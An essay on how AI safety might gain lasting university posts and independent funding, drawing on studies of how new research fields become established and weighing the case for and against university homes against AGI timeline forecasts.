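# How AI safety could gain lasting university posts and independent funding

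## What makes a subject a university discipline, and where AI safety stands

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including harm from people losing control of them. Some researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as giving usable instructions for a chemical weapon. Some look inside models to learn how they reach an answer. Others study how a person could supervise a system that knows more about the task than the supervisor does. Nearly half the field works on policy, governance and advocacy. People in the field disagree about what it includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that it includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, whether the research concerns biased algorithms, privacy or catastrophes. They find that in practice many AI safety researchers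 talk as if only catastrophic risks from future systems counted, or treat the subject as a branch of safety engineering, the older field concerned with keeping aircraft and industrial plants from failing.

Roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. The 2025 figures come from a list of organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool, with the number of relevant staff at each estimated from its website. Sorted by employer, the list has about 185 people in universities, 135 in government bodies, 110 in the large AI companies and 680 in nonprofits and smaller firms.

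The company number is probably far too low. A later tally of four frontier companies (the firms that build the most capable models) found about 373 full-time safety staff, 3.4% of a workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI alone had about 200, where the 2025 list had 25. Hiring between the two counts and a looser definition of safety work may each explain part of the gap. The university number could be too low or too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group in Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18 when the list gave 10, while someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there belonged on the list. The list also missed many Chinese groups. And it counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it could easily leave out a computer science professor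 who spends half the week on the subject.

Even so, most of the work happens outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in an AI news publication, attributes this largely to companies having the computing power and nonprofits being able to move faster than a university laboratory. But US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding research on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values), so the nonprofits rely on a few donors. One of these, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups and individuals working on advanced AI; it is also Transformer's main funder. The field therefore has people and money, but very few posts that would survive if a company changed its strategy or a donor withdrew.

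### Fields, disciplines, departments and centres

A field is any group of researchers who work on shared problems and cite one another, whether or not a university recognises it. A discipline is a field that hires its own professors, trains its own doctoral students and judges its own work, so it needs universities to cooperate. Hammarfelt reviewed the many attempts to define the word and concludes that the most ambitious definitions rely more on organisation (who controls degrees, publication channels and jobs) than on subject matter. In the definition Hammarfelt quotes from the social theorist Stephen Turner, people with degrees in a discipline hold the posts that award those degrees. People with economics degrees, for example, hold the posts that award economics degrees, and economics departments at different universities take one another's students. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs also requires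 that a large number of colleges and universities have a degree-granting department in the subject, a requirement so strict that even astronomy may not meet it.

AI safety is plainly a field, but it is not a discipline by Turner's standard, since hardly anyone holds a degree in it and the loop has not started. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do call it a discipline, but the difference is one of wording. They explain in a footnote that they use the two words interchangeably, and they invite readers who reserve "discipline" for subjects with their own departments to read "field" instead.

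A university maintains a discipline through a department, which usually controls permanent professorships, doctoral admissions, the core courses doctoral students must take, and an annual line in the university's budget. Menand (2010), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, dates the creation of departments in the United States to between 1870 and 1915. An association of amateurs had covered all the social sciences since 1865, but it broke up after 1880 as historians, economists and political scientists founded their own national associations. By 1900 most of the leading universities were organized into departments.

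A research centre brings together people who share an interest, but it usually lacks most of what a department controls. The University of California, which has ten campuses, sets out these limits in unusual detail. Under its *Regents Policy 2307* (1993), a research unit gets no budgeted faculty posts and cannot confer the title of professor, unless the university's president authorises an exception. The university's *V. Research Units* distinguishes an institute (a major unit that cuts across departments) from a centre (a small unit for one designated area), but neither may teach courses for credit without special permission. A unit that spans several campuses dissolves automatically after five years unless it applies for renewal, and a successful one typically lasts fifteen. The availability of outside money cannot be the only reason for creating or continuing one. Under UC Santa Cruz's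 *Organized Research Unit (ORU) Review Process*, a committee also reviews each single-campus unit at least every five years, and from the fifteenth year the unit must justify its continued existence.

Professors who work in a centre therefore hold their posts elsewhere. Stanford University's *Our People*, the staff page of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, lists professors of aeronautics, management science and computer science among the affiliated faculty. Their home departments ordinarily decide whom to promote. When one of these professors retires, the department can ordinarily fill the post with somebody who has no interest in AI safety, and the centre has no say.

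The word "centre" doesn't show whether a unit can have permanent posts of its own. At the University of Hawaii, state funding lets research units have permanent faculty posts, and a professor can hold tenure (a post the university can end only for serious cause) in a unit instead of a department. Outsiders can't tell much from a proposal for a new centre until they know whether the posts will belong to the centre or to a department.

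### Hard money, soft money and the conditions on each

Universities call funding hard money when they have committed it permanently, as with salaries from the core budget, and soft money when it ends on a set date. Most research grants are soft money, and the largest sums now reaching academic AI safety tend to be too. For instance, the UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has announced its first 60 grants and brought total support for alignment research to £27 million. Its partners include the AI company Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charities. Such grants can pay for excellent work, but they fit poorly with university timescales. A doctorate often takes four years, so a three-year grant can run out before the student finishes.

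An endowment turns a single payment into hard money. The university invests the capital and spends only part of the return, so that the capital lasts. If it spends 4% a year, a $5 million endowment yields $200,000 a year, which might cover one senior professor and some research costs. A professorship funded this way is called an endowed chair, but a post called a "chair" does not necessarily have such lasting funding. The University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* reports that the AI safety researchers Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud received chairs for five-year terms.

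Outside money also differs in how much of it the university can use for its own running costs. Overhead, or indirect cost, is a percentage that a university adds to a grant to pay for things such as buildings, electricity and accountants. At a rate of 50%, a project that spends $100,000 on salaries and equipment costs the funder $150,000. The University of Utah's *Funding Determination* requires the full negotiated rate in every sponsored budget unless someone has approved a waiver. Philanthropic gifts mostly carry no overhead, according to the University of Louisville's *Sponsored Project or Gift Designation*, and Louisville automatically classes any money that does include overhead as a sponsored project. Of a $1 million grant at a 50% rate, about $667,000 goes to the research. All of a $1 million gift may go to the research, but the university then has to cover the overhead from other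 funds.

Whether money comes as a gift or under a sponsored research contract bears most directly on independence. Under Utah's definition, a sponsored project commits the university to a particular line of inquiry, usually with a line-by-line budget. The sponsor may audit the accounts, take back unspent money, release each instalment only if it is satisfied with progress, claim data or patent rights, and ask for confidentiality. A donor gives up nearly all of these powers. The donor can restrict a gift to a broad purpose and expect reports on how the university spent it, but keeps no controlling interest and normally cannot get the money back. UIDP's *Contract Accord 11*, a guide from a partnership of universities and companies, sets similar conditions for gifts from companies: they must be irrevocable, must not depend on a defined piece of work, and must not give the company any intellectual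 property or a preview of publications.

Utah treats all government money as sponsored, so public funding, which many people would consider the most independent kind, comes with more paperwork and more formal conditions than a gift from a company. A company can't take back an irrevocable gift, but it doesn't have to give again. A research group that will need a second gift in three years therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor, whatever the first gift's conditions were.

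### Departments and degrees as of December 2026

Searches in English and Chinese on 6 December 2026 found no university department of AI safety, and no bachelor's or master's degree in the subject that was already being taught. The searches were limited and could have missed a small or recent programme.

The closest thing to a master's in AI safety is a two-year degree that the University of Florida's engineering college is developing. The college's *Education* page describes it as the first interdisciplinary master's programme in AI safety. SimulaMet in Norway has an AI safety department, founded in spring 2026 according to its *AI Safety* page, but SimulaMet is a research institute and the department is a research team.

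At doctoral level, however, the University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* offers a PhD in Safe AI, which York calls the UK's first multidisciplinary doctoral programme devoted solely to the safety of AI. According to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*, only about 12 students start each September, for a total of 60 over five years. The first group began in 2024, so the last should start in 2028. The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *Training the next generation of experts* describes a second British programme, which concentrates on symbolic AI, meaning systems built from explicit rules and logic that people can read and check.

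Whether York's doctorate is a degree "in AI safety" depends on where the field's boundaries lie, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe as disputed. Its research concerns the safety assurance of increasingly autonomous systems over their whole working lives, which is close to safety engineering. Someone who thinks the field is mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems might not recognise it as AI safety. It counts under the broad definition, and it is the best evidence that a university will put the subject's name on a degree.

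AI in general has had no such difficulty. *Universities cater to AI study demand* (Zou, 2026) reports that more than 600 Chinese universities have launched undergraduate AI programmes as of 2026, compared with 35 that had approval in 2018. Universities are also adding programmes in neighbouring subjects. The University of Oxford's *Faculty of Law and DPIR launch new MSc in Law, Governance and AI* announces a one-year master's due to take its first students in the 2027–28 academic year. Universities can evidently create AI programmes quickly when they see demand, but they have not yet done so for AI safety.

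### A stable home and independent funding are separate goals

Having a department would not be enough to end AI safety's dependence on companies and donors. Computer science has departments, tenure and doctoral programmes nearly everywhere, yet Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, and that the best language models are closed to everyone except their developers. A tenured professor who wants to study the inner workings of those models needs a company's permission, so tenure protects the professor's salary more than the choice of research question.

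York's doctoral centre is in the opposite position, with public money but a fixed number of intakes. Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence had neither advantage when it opened. Campus Technology reported in *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI* (2022) that a research institute at Underwriters Laboratories, a product-safety organisation, had committed $7 million over three years and was to lead the research jointly with the university.

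An example with both is harder to find, and the best available one is not about AI safety. In 2025, the University at Buffalo announced a Department of AI and Society that belongs jointly to engineering and to arts and sciences and plans to offer its own degrees (*UB to launch Department of AI and Society this fall*). New York State is providing $5 million for computing equipment and new faculty (University at Buffalo, *Here is how we harness AI innovation*).

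| | Independent of companies and private donors | Dependent on a company or single sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Stable home | Buffalo's Department of AI and Society: a department with state money (AI in general) | Computer science: departments everywhere, but companies control the leading models and the computing power |
| No stable home | York's PhD in Safe AI: public money, five yearly intakes | Northwestern's machine intelligence safety centre at its 2022 launch: three years of money from one sponsor that shared the lead |

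Buffalo's place in the table is the least secure of the four. A state government is also a single source, and $5 million will not pay professors for a whole career. The department will be permanent only if the university keeps paying those salaries from its own budget after the state's money runs out.

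## What lets a new field last

Universities have faced Buffalo's decision with hundreds of subjects before, and sociologists have tried to explain why some get a permanent commitment and others fade away. The best-known general account, *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005), treats a new field as something close to a political movement. It sets out the social conditions under which such a movement is most likely to start, gain prestige and reach some institutional stability. People in AI safety noticed the theory fairly early. Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel about it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first AI safety organisations, in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014).

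### Complaints, resources, recruits and framing

Frickel and Gross define a movement as a group of people who pursue a research programme together while other scholars resist it. They offer four propositions about conditions that make an outcome more likely for such groups but don't guarantee it.

A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main ideas of their day. In AI safety, for example, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argues that AI researchers went wrong in building machines that pursue fixed objectives. A doctoral student with the same complaint would be much easier to ignore. Complaints can also come from newcomers. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, an essay on Frickel and Gross's theory, gives their example of the women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the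 accepted ideas did not fit their experience.

A movement is more likely to succeed if its members can get resources, by which Frickel and Gross mean money, jobs and organisational support. The study of genetic circuits, in which biologists assemble genes into simple control systems, benefited in this way. Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* describes how US government programmes, including one from the defence research agency DARPA in 1997, brought interested scientists together. Two influential papers followed in 2000.

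A new field's success also depends on places to recruit people, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and departments. AI itself had the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where many of its researchers first met in person and agreed on the field's main aims.

The last proposition, on framing, is that members of a movement have to present their ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people already in the host field. Frickel and Gross connect this to intellectual identity, scholars' sense of what kind of thinker they are. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* suggests German academic life between the wars as an illustration. A few reactionary authors wrote in tune with the pessimism around them, which seems to have greatly affected how social science developed. The example is a useful warning that a frame can succeed whether or not the ideas are any good.

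The essay also objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for generalisations about helpful conditions that give little detail on how particular institutions and networks produced particular results. The proposition about framing also can never turn out false if the only way to tell whether a frame suited the host field is to see whether the movement succeeded. The theory is more useful as a checklist than for predicting which fields will survive.

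Donald Hambrick and Ming-Jer Chen proposed a different account in *New Academic Fields as Admittance-Seeking Social Movements* (2008). They studied strategic management, the field that examines why some companies do better than others. Business schools had long taught a course called business policy, mostly through case histories of single companies, and its teachers had little standing as researchers. During the 1970s and 1980s, these teachers and their students built a research field. The *Strategic Management Journal* began in 1980, and a learned society followed soon after. Hambrick and Chen attribute the change to differentiation (persuading others that important problems exist which no established field handles), mobilisation (gathering people, money and places to meet) and legitimacy building (convincing established scholars that the work meets their standards). Researchers in strategic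 management built legitimacy by adopting theories and statistical methods that neighbouring fields already respected.

Hambrick and Chen's mobilisation covers much the same ground as Frickel and Gross's resources and recruiting places, but the two accounts differ over how a new field relates to its hosts. Frickel and Gross include resistance in their definition of a movement, and their founders begin with a grievance. Hambrick and Chen's founders want to be admitted, so they have reason to play down any grievance and copy the habits of the people who control admission. The field then has to look different enough to need its own posts and similar enough to deserve them, a tension that Frickel and Gross's 2005 theory mostly leaves out. An AI safety group that publishes only work that suits machine learning conferences will win respect there, but it may then struggle to explain why computer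 science should hire for AI safety separately.

Hambrick and Chen base their account mainly on the success of one field, strategic management. It started with an advantage that few new fields have, since business schools were already paying people to teach the course.

### When a field can survive without its first funders

A field that has won admission to universities may still not last, so Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment needed a test of its security that they could apply to its history year by year. In the main report on their project, Snodin calls a field self-sustaining when it can attract the money and expertise it needs without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. In practice, they looked for steady funding from varied sources, many research groups regularly applying for it, and a shared identity, meaning that researchers had common goals and basic knowledge and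 agreed on the main problems.

The researchers compared ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a particular technology. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, mostly using Wikipedia and web searches, and wrote a timeline of its history. For each year, usually from 1920 to 2020, they also recorded whether each of 29 factors was present, such as an early prototype, a prestigious advocate, or a network of at least five or so researchers in regular contact. The person who collected this information for a field also chose the year the field became self-sustaining.

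In 1993 a few theorists were working on quantum computing, apparently with money meant for basic physics, and Snodin and Kinniment think this was too little to keep a field going. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method by which a quantum computer could break widely used encryption. By 1996 physicists had built a first quantum logic gate and the US government was organising workshops and asking for research proposals, so Snodin and Kinniment date the field's establishment to that year.

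DNA nanotechnology, which uses DNA as a building material, took much longer. Ned Seeman worked on it largely alone for about 20 years, until the techniques were good enough to attract other groups. Snodin chose 2001, partly because several groups existed by then and partly because the United States had just begun a national nanotechnology programme.

Research on RNA vaccines nearly ended before the field was established. It began with a strong result in the early 1990s, but deadly side effects in animals then convinced many people that it was a dead end. Two scientists in particular worked on the problem for around a decade, and the field's establishment is dated to 2005, when researchers found a way to prevent the extreme inflammation the vaccines caused.

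Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining. The time from the first deliberate work on the technology ranged from 5 years for genetic circuits to 63 for cultivated meat, with a median of 18.

The two fields that never became self-sustaining were atomically precise manufacturing (building objects by positioning individual atoms or molecules) and strategies for engineered negligible senescence (SENS), a programme for repairing the damage of ageing. One had had 31 years to do so and the other 40. Lack of money does not explain their failure, since both had received what Snodin calls risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more, which means over $1 million a year in 1990 dollars from sources that accept a real chance of failure. All eight successful fields also had such funding, and some took more than ten years after it began to become self-sustaining.

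Unlike the other fields, atomically precise manufacturing and cryonics had no early prototype and met opposition from mainstream scientists, which in both cases became a public quarrel. The lack of a prototype and the opposition may not be separate causes. If nobody knows how to build what a field promises, there will be no prototype, and scientists will have good reason to be sceptical. Snodin similarly suggests that a missing prototype may be a sign of a very ambitious goal that is still far off. These two cases therefore do not show that a field must avoid public quarrels at all costs.

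Fields did not need a prestigious advocate, international competition or a technology that easily excited the public to become self-sustaining. Each of these was absent from most of the eight fields in the year they reached that point. The finding about advocates is in tension with Frickel and Gross's emphasis on high-status scholars, although their proposition is about how movements start and Snodin and Kinniment's dates are about when fields become secure. The total number of factors present was a better guide. A field with fewer than about 13 of the 29 was unlikely to become self-sustaining in the following year, while one with more than 20 had a fairly good chance. Snodin takes this as weak evidence that broad progress matters more than any single well-aimed intervention.

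A field needs to be both self-sustaining and independent. It could pass Snodin and Kinniment's test for being self-sustaining on industry money that biases its research, because the test depends on the number of funders and not on their interests. If thirty companies selling the same product each funded a few laboratories, the field would not rely on any one of them, but all thirty would lose from a finding that the product is dangerous. Cultivated meat comes fairly close to this. The Dutch government, for years a major source of money, had cut its support by 2010. Kinniment dates the field's establishment to 2013, when researchers presented a burger paid for by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, after which private investment grew substantially. Those investors made the field less fragile, but they also needed the product to sell. AI safety could likewise pass the test if several frontier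 companies each funded a share of it, even though all of them profit from releasing models.

### Tools that other people want to use

A prototype shows outsiders that something works and gives them something to use. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) makes a much broader claim of this kind. It traces the origins of more than 350 fields from across science and finds that they consistently emerged when researchers developed a new method or tool. About a quarter of the fields, such as econometrics and X-ray crystallography, are themselves methods. New statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each made more than ten fields possible. Krauss argues that specific theories, large teams, extra funding and luck are not common to the fields in the way that new methods and tools are.

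This is the largest collection of cases in the literature discussed here, but it is about how fields begin. A tool may be needed to start a field and still do nothing to secure professorships in it thirty years later. A list of successful fields also leaves out the good tools that never led to one. And since nearly all scientists use tools, anyone looking back at the origins of an existing field will usually find one that mattered. Bioethics, which grew out of moral questions about medicine and research, does not fit the pattern easily.

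AI safety research could gain supporters who don't share the field's worries if it produces techniques they can use. For example, a biologist or a bank that uses AI might want to trace how a model reaches its answer, even with no view on catastrophic risk. The half of the field that works on policy and advocacy has no obvious equivalent to offer, and may have to depend more on how it frames its work.

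### Whether a university has posts to give

A new tool also needs professors who are free to take it up. Jappe and Heinze (2016), in *Institutional Context and Growth of New Research Fields*, examined how quickly state universities in Germany and the United States took up two breakthroughs that later won Nobel Prizes. One was the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image individual atoms. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer developed it at IBM's Swiss laboratory in 1982. The other was the 1985 discovery of buckminsterfullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules.

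A university counted as an early adopter if its scientists published at least five papers citing the breakthrough within about five years. Four American universities and two German ones qualified for the microscope, while six American universities and no German ones qualified for the carbon molecules. German universities made up most of the late group in both cases.

Jappe and Heinze attribute the gap largely to the supply of professors and money. A university that is adding posts can take up a new field without closing anything, which they call layering. When the number of posts is fixed, the new field can grow only if an old one shrinks. They call this displacement, and professors in the old field will use their influence to prevent or delay it. Between 1980 and 2010, the University of California grew from 5,155 professors to 8,552, while Bavaria's state universities grew from 2,490 to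 2,952. Professors also made up 45% of California's scientific staff in the mid-1980s but only 22% of Bavaria's, so a much larger share of Californian researchers could decide for themselves to change subject.

Events at Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University show how much this can matter. Binnig, the microscope's inventor and by then a Nobel laureate, led an IBM group there for ten years from 1987. But as an honorary professor he could not supervise the habilitation, the qualification that German academics needed for a professorship. Wolfgang Heckl, a member of the group, earned it under another physicist and won a prize for the work. The physics faculty still could not hire him, because its number of professors was falling (from 42 in 1988 to 35 in 2005). Heckl took a post in geosciences instead. The senior professors there thought the microscope had little to do with their discipline, and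 he had to fund his whole research group from outside grants.

Jappe and Heinze measured how fast universities took up a field, not whether they kept it. Two of their cases had opposite outcomes. At the University of California, Los Angeles, four professors moved into fullerene research in 1990 and quickly became central to it, publishing about 39 joint papers between them in under three years. They depended heavily on grants, and two of them deliberately overspent, hoping to win more. By 1993 two of the four had left, one for a post that would cover the resulting debts, and another had changed subject. Only one carried on with fullerenes, and the university's output in the area dropped.

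The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg started work on the subject in 1995, a decade after the discovery, with only one professor who had experience in it. In the mid-2000s, a wave of retirements opened 100 full professorships and 58 associate ones within a few years. The university's leaders had already made the area a priority, and they appointed ten professors with related specialities. Publicly funded research centres followed. Despite its late start, the university ended up with far more permanent posts in the subject than Los Angeles did.

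A comparison of two universities cannot settle the matter, and Jappe and Heinze took their case studies from California and Bavaria because comparable long-run data existed only there. Still, the contrast suggests that the timing of job openings matters more for AI safety than how fast the field can start. More than 600 Chinese universities have new undergraduate AI programmes that need teachers, and some of those teachers could be AI safety researchers even if no degree is named after the subject.

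### Placing people in other disciplines

The best statistical evidence on how disciplines obtain permanent places comes from nineteenth-century Germany, where physiology, zoology and several other life sciences won their own research institutes. These institutes combined laboratories with teaching and were forerunners of modern departments. In *The Politics of Innovation*, Habinek (2016) assembled records of 205 such institutes in 22 disciplines at 18 universities between 1770 and 1890, and of 552 appointments of directors.

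Habinek used the appointments to measure how often each discipline placed its people in charge of institutes in other disciplines. When this measure rose by one percentage point, the chance that a university without an institute in the discipline would found one the next year rose by about 13%. Comparing each university only with itself over time reduced the figure to 11%. When Habinek also allowed the relationship to change over the century, the estimate stayed about as large but became too imprecise to be statistically significant.

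This is probably because a physiologist who runs an anatomy institute can argue from inside the university for a physiology institute when the budget is being decided. Well-placed candidates could also bargain. Hermann Helmholtz, for example, moved to Heidelberg in the 1850s on condition that the university provide better facilities for physiological research.

Professional associations had no detectable effect on the founding of institutes. In 1850 the only life sciences with their own associations were agriculture, forestry and veterinary medicine, which had eight institutes between them. Physiology had 12 institutes and no association. By 1890 it had 19, but it had no association until 1903. The three early associations, meanwhile, had all collapsed. Habinek concludes that professional organisation resulted from successful discipline-building and did not cause it. Founders of fields often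 begin with a society and a journal. These may well help with recruiting, but the German record gives no reason to think that they lead universities to create posts.

Government reform of German universities mattered more through the academic job market than through new institutes, which it did not directly produce. As German states absorbed smaller territories and put several universities under one ministry, professors could move between them more easily, and the reformed universities placed more and more of their people elsewhere. In *Field Formation in Intellectual Networks*, Habinek (2016) describes disciplines as coalitions that need support from patrons, the public and other scientists, and says that the successful ones fitted themselves into the work of universities and other disciplines.

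The effect of student demand is harder to judge. *State-building and the Origins of Disciplinary Specialization in Nineteenth Century Germany*, which draws on appointments of full professors, treats the late-century surge in enrolments as a necessary condition for organising universities by discipline. But *The Politics of Innovation* reports that universities did not set up more institutes as their own student numbers rose. Enrolments grew fastest in the 1880s, when most universities already had institutes for the main disciplines. More students may help a university system specialise without helping any particular new subject.

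The same records show that a field can lose even a secure place in universities. Natural history had institutes at eight universities in 1850 but only one in 1890, and that one mainly served as an administrative link between zoology and mineralogy.

### The missing failures

All these studies mostly cover fields that survived, because fields that fail early leave few records. Studying the surviving records more carefully cannot fix this. If a hundred new fields each had a useful tool and a respected founder, and ten survived, someone who studied only those ten would find both every time. They might conclude that the tool and the founder explained the survival, even though the ninety failed fields had them too.

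Frickel and Gross deliberately included failed movements, but only as illustrations, so their cases cannot show how often a condition leads to success. Krauss began with fields that exist, and Jappe and Heinze began with two discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize. Habinek's data are the strongest of the set on this point because they include disciplines that stagnated, but they omit any subject for which no university founded an institute.

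Snodin and Kinniment's comparison included only two failed fields, and Snodin says they may have known of these through communities interested in futurism and effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good). People in these communities may be unusually drawn to ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject. The comparison could therefore reflect which failures the two researchers had heard of more than why fields fail.

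The choice of establishment years may also have biased the results. Snodin acknowledges that because one person recorded both the factors and the establishment year for a field, that person may have favoured a year in which several factors appeared together. Some of the reasoning is also circular. Kinniment chose 1996 for quantum computing partly because the US government had announced its interest, so it would be unsurprising if new money arrived around the time a field was established. Snodin found that the relationship with the number of factors held for other reasonable choices of year, but this does not show which factors caused the change.

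Nearly all the evidence also concerns natural science and technology. AI safety has no single device to build, and about half the people in the field do no technical research. Biomedical engineering, which developed between medicine and engineering, may be a closer precedent than quantum computing.

### Conditions to carry forward

A condition deserves more weight when studies with different weaknesses both point to it. On that basis, a new field has the best chance of lasting when it has:

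- a method or result that people outside the field want to use for their own reasons;
- several funders with different interests, so that the work would survive the loss of any one of them and no shared interest decides what gets studied;
- candidates ready when universities are adding professorships or replacing many retiring professors;
- members who already hold posts in other departments and can argue there for more;
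- laboratories, workshops or courses where newcomers learn the work and meet the people doing it;
- neighbours who regard the research as competent, even if they disagree about how much it matters.

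## Deciding whether AI safety should seek university homes at all

People in AI safety disagree about whether the field belongs in universities at all. Supporters think universities offer independence that companies and donors cannot. Sceptics reply that the work is urgent and depends on the newest models, while a university can take years to create a degree. Much of the disagreement depends on how soon each side expects AI to match human experts.

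### The case for universities

Suppose a researcher finds that a widely used safety test misses dangerous behaviour. A company that relies on the test can stop an employee from publishing the result, and a donor who dislikes it can let a nonprofit's grant run out. A tenured professor can publish it and keep the job. In the United States, tenure follows a probation that lasts at most seven years, with a review by the sixth, under the principles of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). AAUP (2022) found that 96.8% of four-year institutions with a tenure system set a fixed length for probation.

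But tenure is becoming harder to find. Inside Higher Ed reports from the same survey that 54% of institutions had replaced tenured or tenure-track posts with less secure ones in the previous five years, compared with 17% in 2004. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows how many institutions added tenured posts over the same period. Still, a new post in AI safety may come without the protection that makes a university attractive. Junior professors also need the approval of senior colleagues for about six years, which may be when they are most willing to try something new.

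A second advantage is that universities already employ people from nearly every discipline the field needs. Deciding whether a company should be liable when its model helps someone commit a crime takes lawyers and economists as well as computer scientists. However, people on the same campus do not necessarily work together. An economist usually wins promotion by publishing in economics journals, so a joint paper on AI liability may count for little towards promotion.

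Students are plentiful too. American universities awarded 2,595 computing doctorates in 2024, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. That is more than twice the estimated number of people working full time on AI safety worldwide. If one in twenty of those graduates chose AI safety, the field would gain about 130 researchers a year.

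Those students would need supervisors, and an excellent machine learning professor may have little useful to say about controlling systems more capable than their overseers. People disagree about how many potential supervisors computer science departments have. Some see thousands because they think general research skill carries over well to AI safety, while others see very few because they think the central problems need researchers who care about those problems in particular.

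Professors can also advise governments without having a commercial stake in the advice. An employee of a frontier company who tells a minister that a new model is safe enough to release has an obvious stake. A professor has none by default, but may acquire one through consulting or a company grant. An adviser without a stake who has seen only public information may also be less useful than one with a stake who has studied the model.

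### The case against

One of the sceptics' main objections is that university researchers have limited access to the strongest models. The best reply is that small, freely available models are good enough for much of the work.

Academic careers also reward work that reviewers already know how to assess. A doctoral student who wants a professorship usually needs several papers at established conferences. A method that makes an image classifier harder to fool can be scored on a standard test and compared with earlier results, but no such test exists for an argument about whether people could correct a system more intelligent than they are. A student who cares most about correcting such systems may still spend five years on image classifiers, because that work leads to a job.

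But reviewers also find mistakes and make researchers state their claims precisely. AI safety may need this more than most fields because many of its researchers work in small organisations with people who share their assumptions. The incentive seriously harms speculative research, but does much less harm to work on deception or harmful compliance, where public tests already exist.

Sceptics also worry that universities would settle the field's methods too early, because a department has to decide what every student must learn. A department founded in 2015 might reasonably have built its courses around the mathematics of idealised rational agents, and would have had to rewrite most of them once language models became the main subject. This objection is stronger against degrees than against professorships. Professors can change subject quickly when they want to, as the fullerene researchers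 in Los Angeles did, but a required course is harder to change because other courses and several colleagues' teaching depend on it.

### How long university investments take

The delay behind the objection about speed can be estimated. The median computing doctorate awarded in the United States in 2024 took 5.7 years from the start of the programme. The average probation before tenure is also 5.7 years, according to Higher Ed Dive. At that pace, a student who starts in September 2027 would finish around May 2033 and, if a university hired them that September, get tenure in about the middle of 2039.

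A new degree takes longer because the university has to approve it first. UC Davis' *New Program Development Review and Approval Process* gives a minimum of 12 to 16 months for a graduate degree, which covers reviews of the budget, by several academic committees and by the wider University of California. Queen's University's *Timeline for Expedited Approvals*, from Canada, gives 16 to 35 months for the fast route. AI safety might not qualify for that route, which is for proposals such as a degree that grows out of a long-standing field within an existing programme.

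If professors submitted a proposal for a doctorate in January 2027, the first students could start between September 2028 and September 2030. They would graduate between 2034 and 2036, and those who became professors straight away would get tenure between 2040 and 2042. AI safety would not meet Turner's test of a discipline until then, because the test requires people with doctorates in the field to hold permanent posts where those doctorates are awarded.

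Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, fall on both sides of these dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts a lesser milestone, "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes as an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with his forecast of a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

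Legg expects full AGI, which could, for example, develop new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, possibly before a doctoral student who started in 2027 had graduated.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates from a panel of AI experts in spring 2026. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters,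 people with unusually good records at prediction, gave a median of 2047.

Legg and the panel disagree by less than their dates of 2028 and 2050 suggest, because the panel's definition of AGI is closer to Legg's full AGI, but they are still nearly two decades apart. Multiplying the panel's 80% by its 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the student who starts in 2027 would have about an 80% chance of getting tenure before AGI arrives.

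The panel's forecasts of AI progress may have been too slow. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. More recently, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded that an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This forecast relied heavily on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

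Company leaders also expect human-level AI sooner than they did before, though their forecasts should be discounted somewhat. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put it five to ten years away in December 2025, and two to three years away in October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Hassabis admits using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously.

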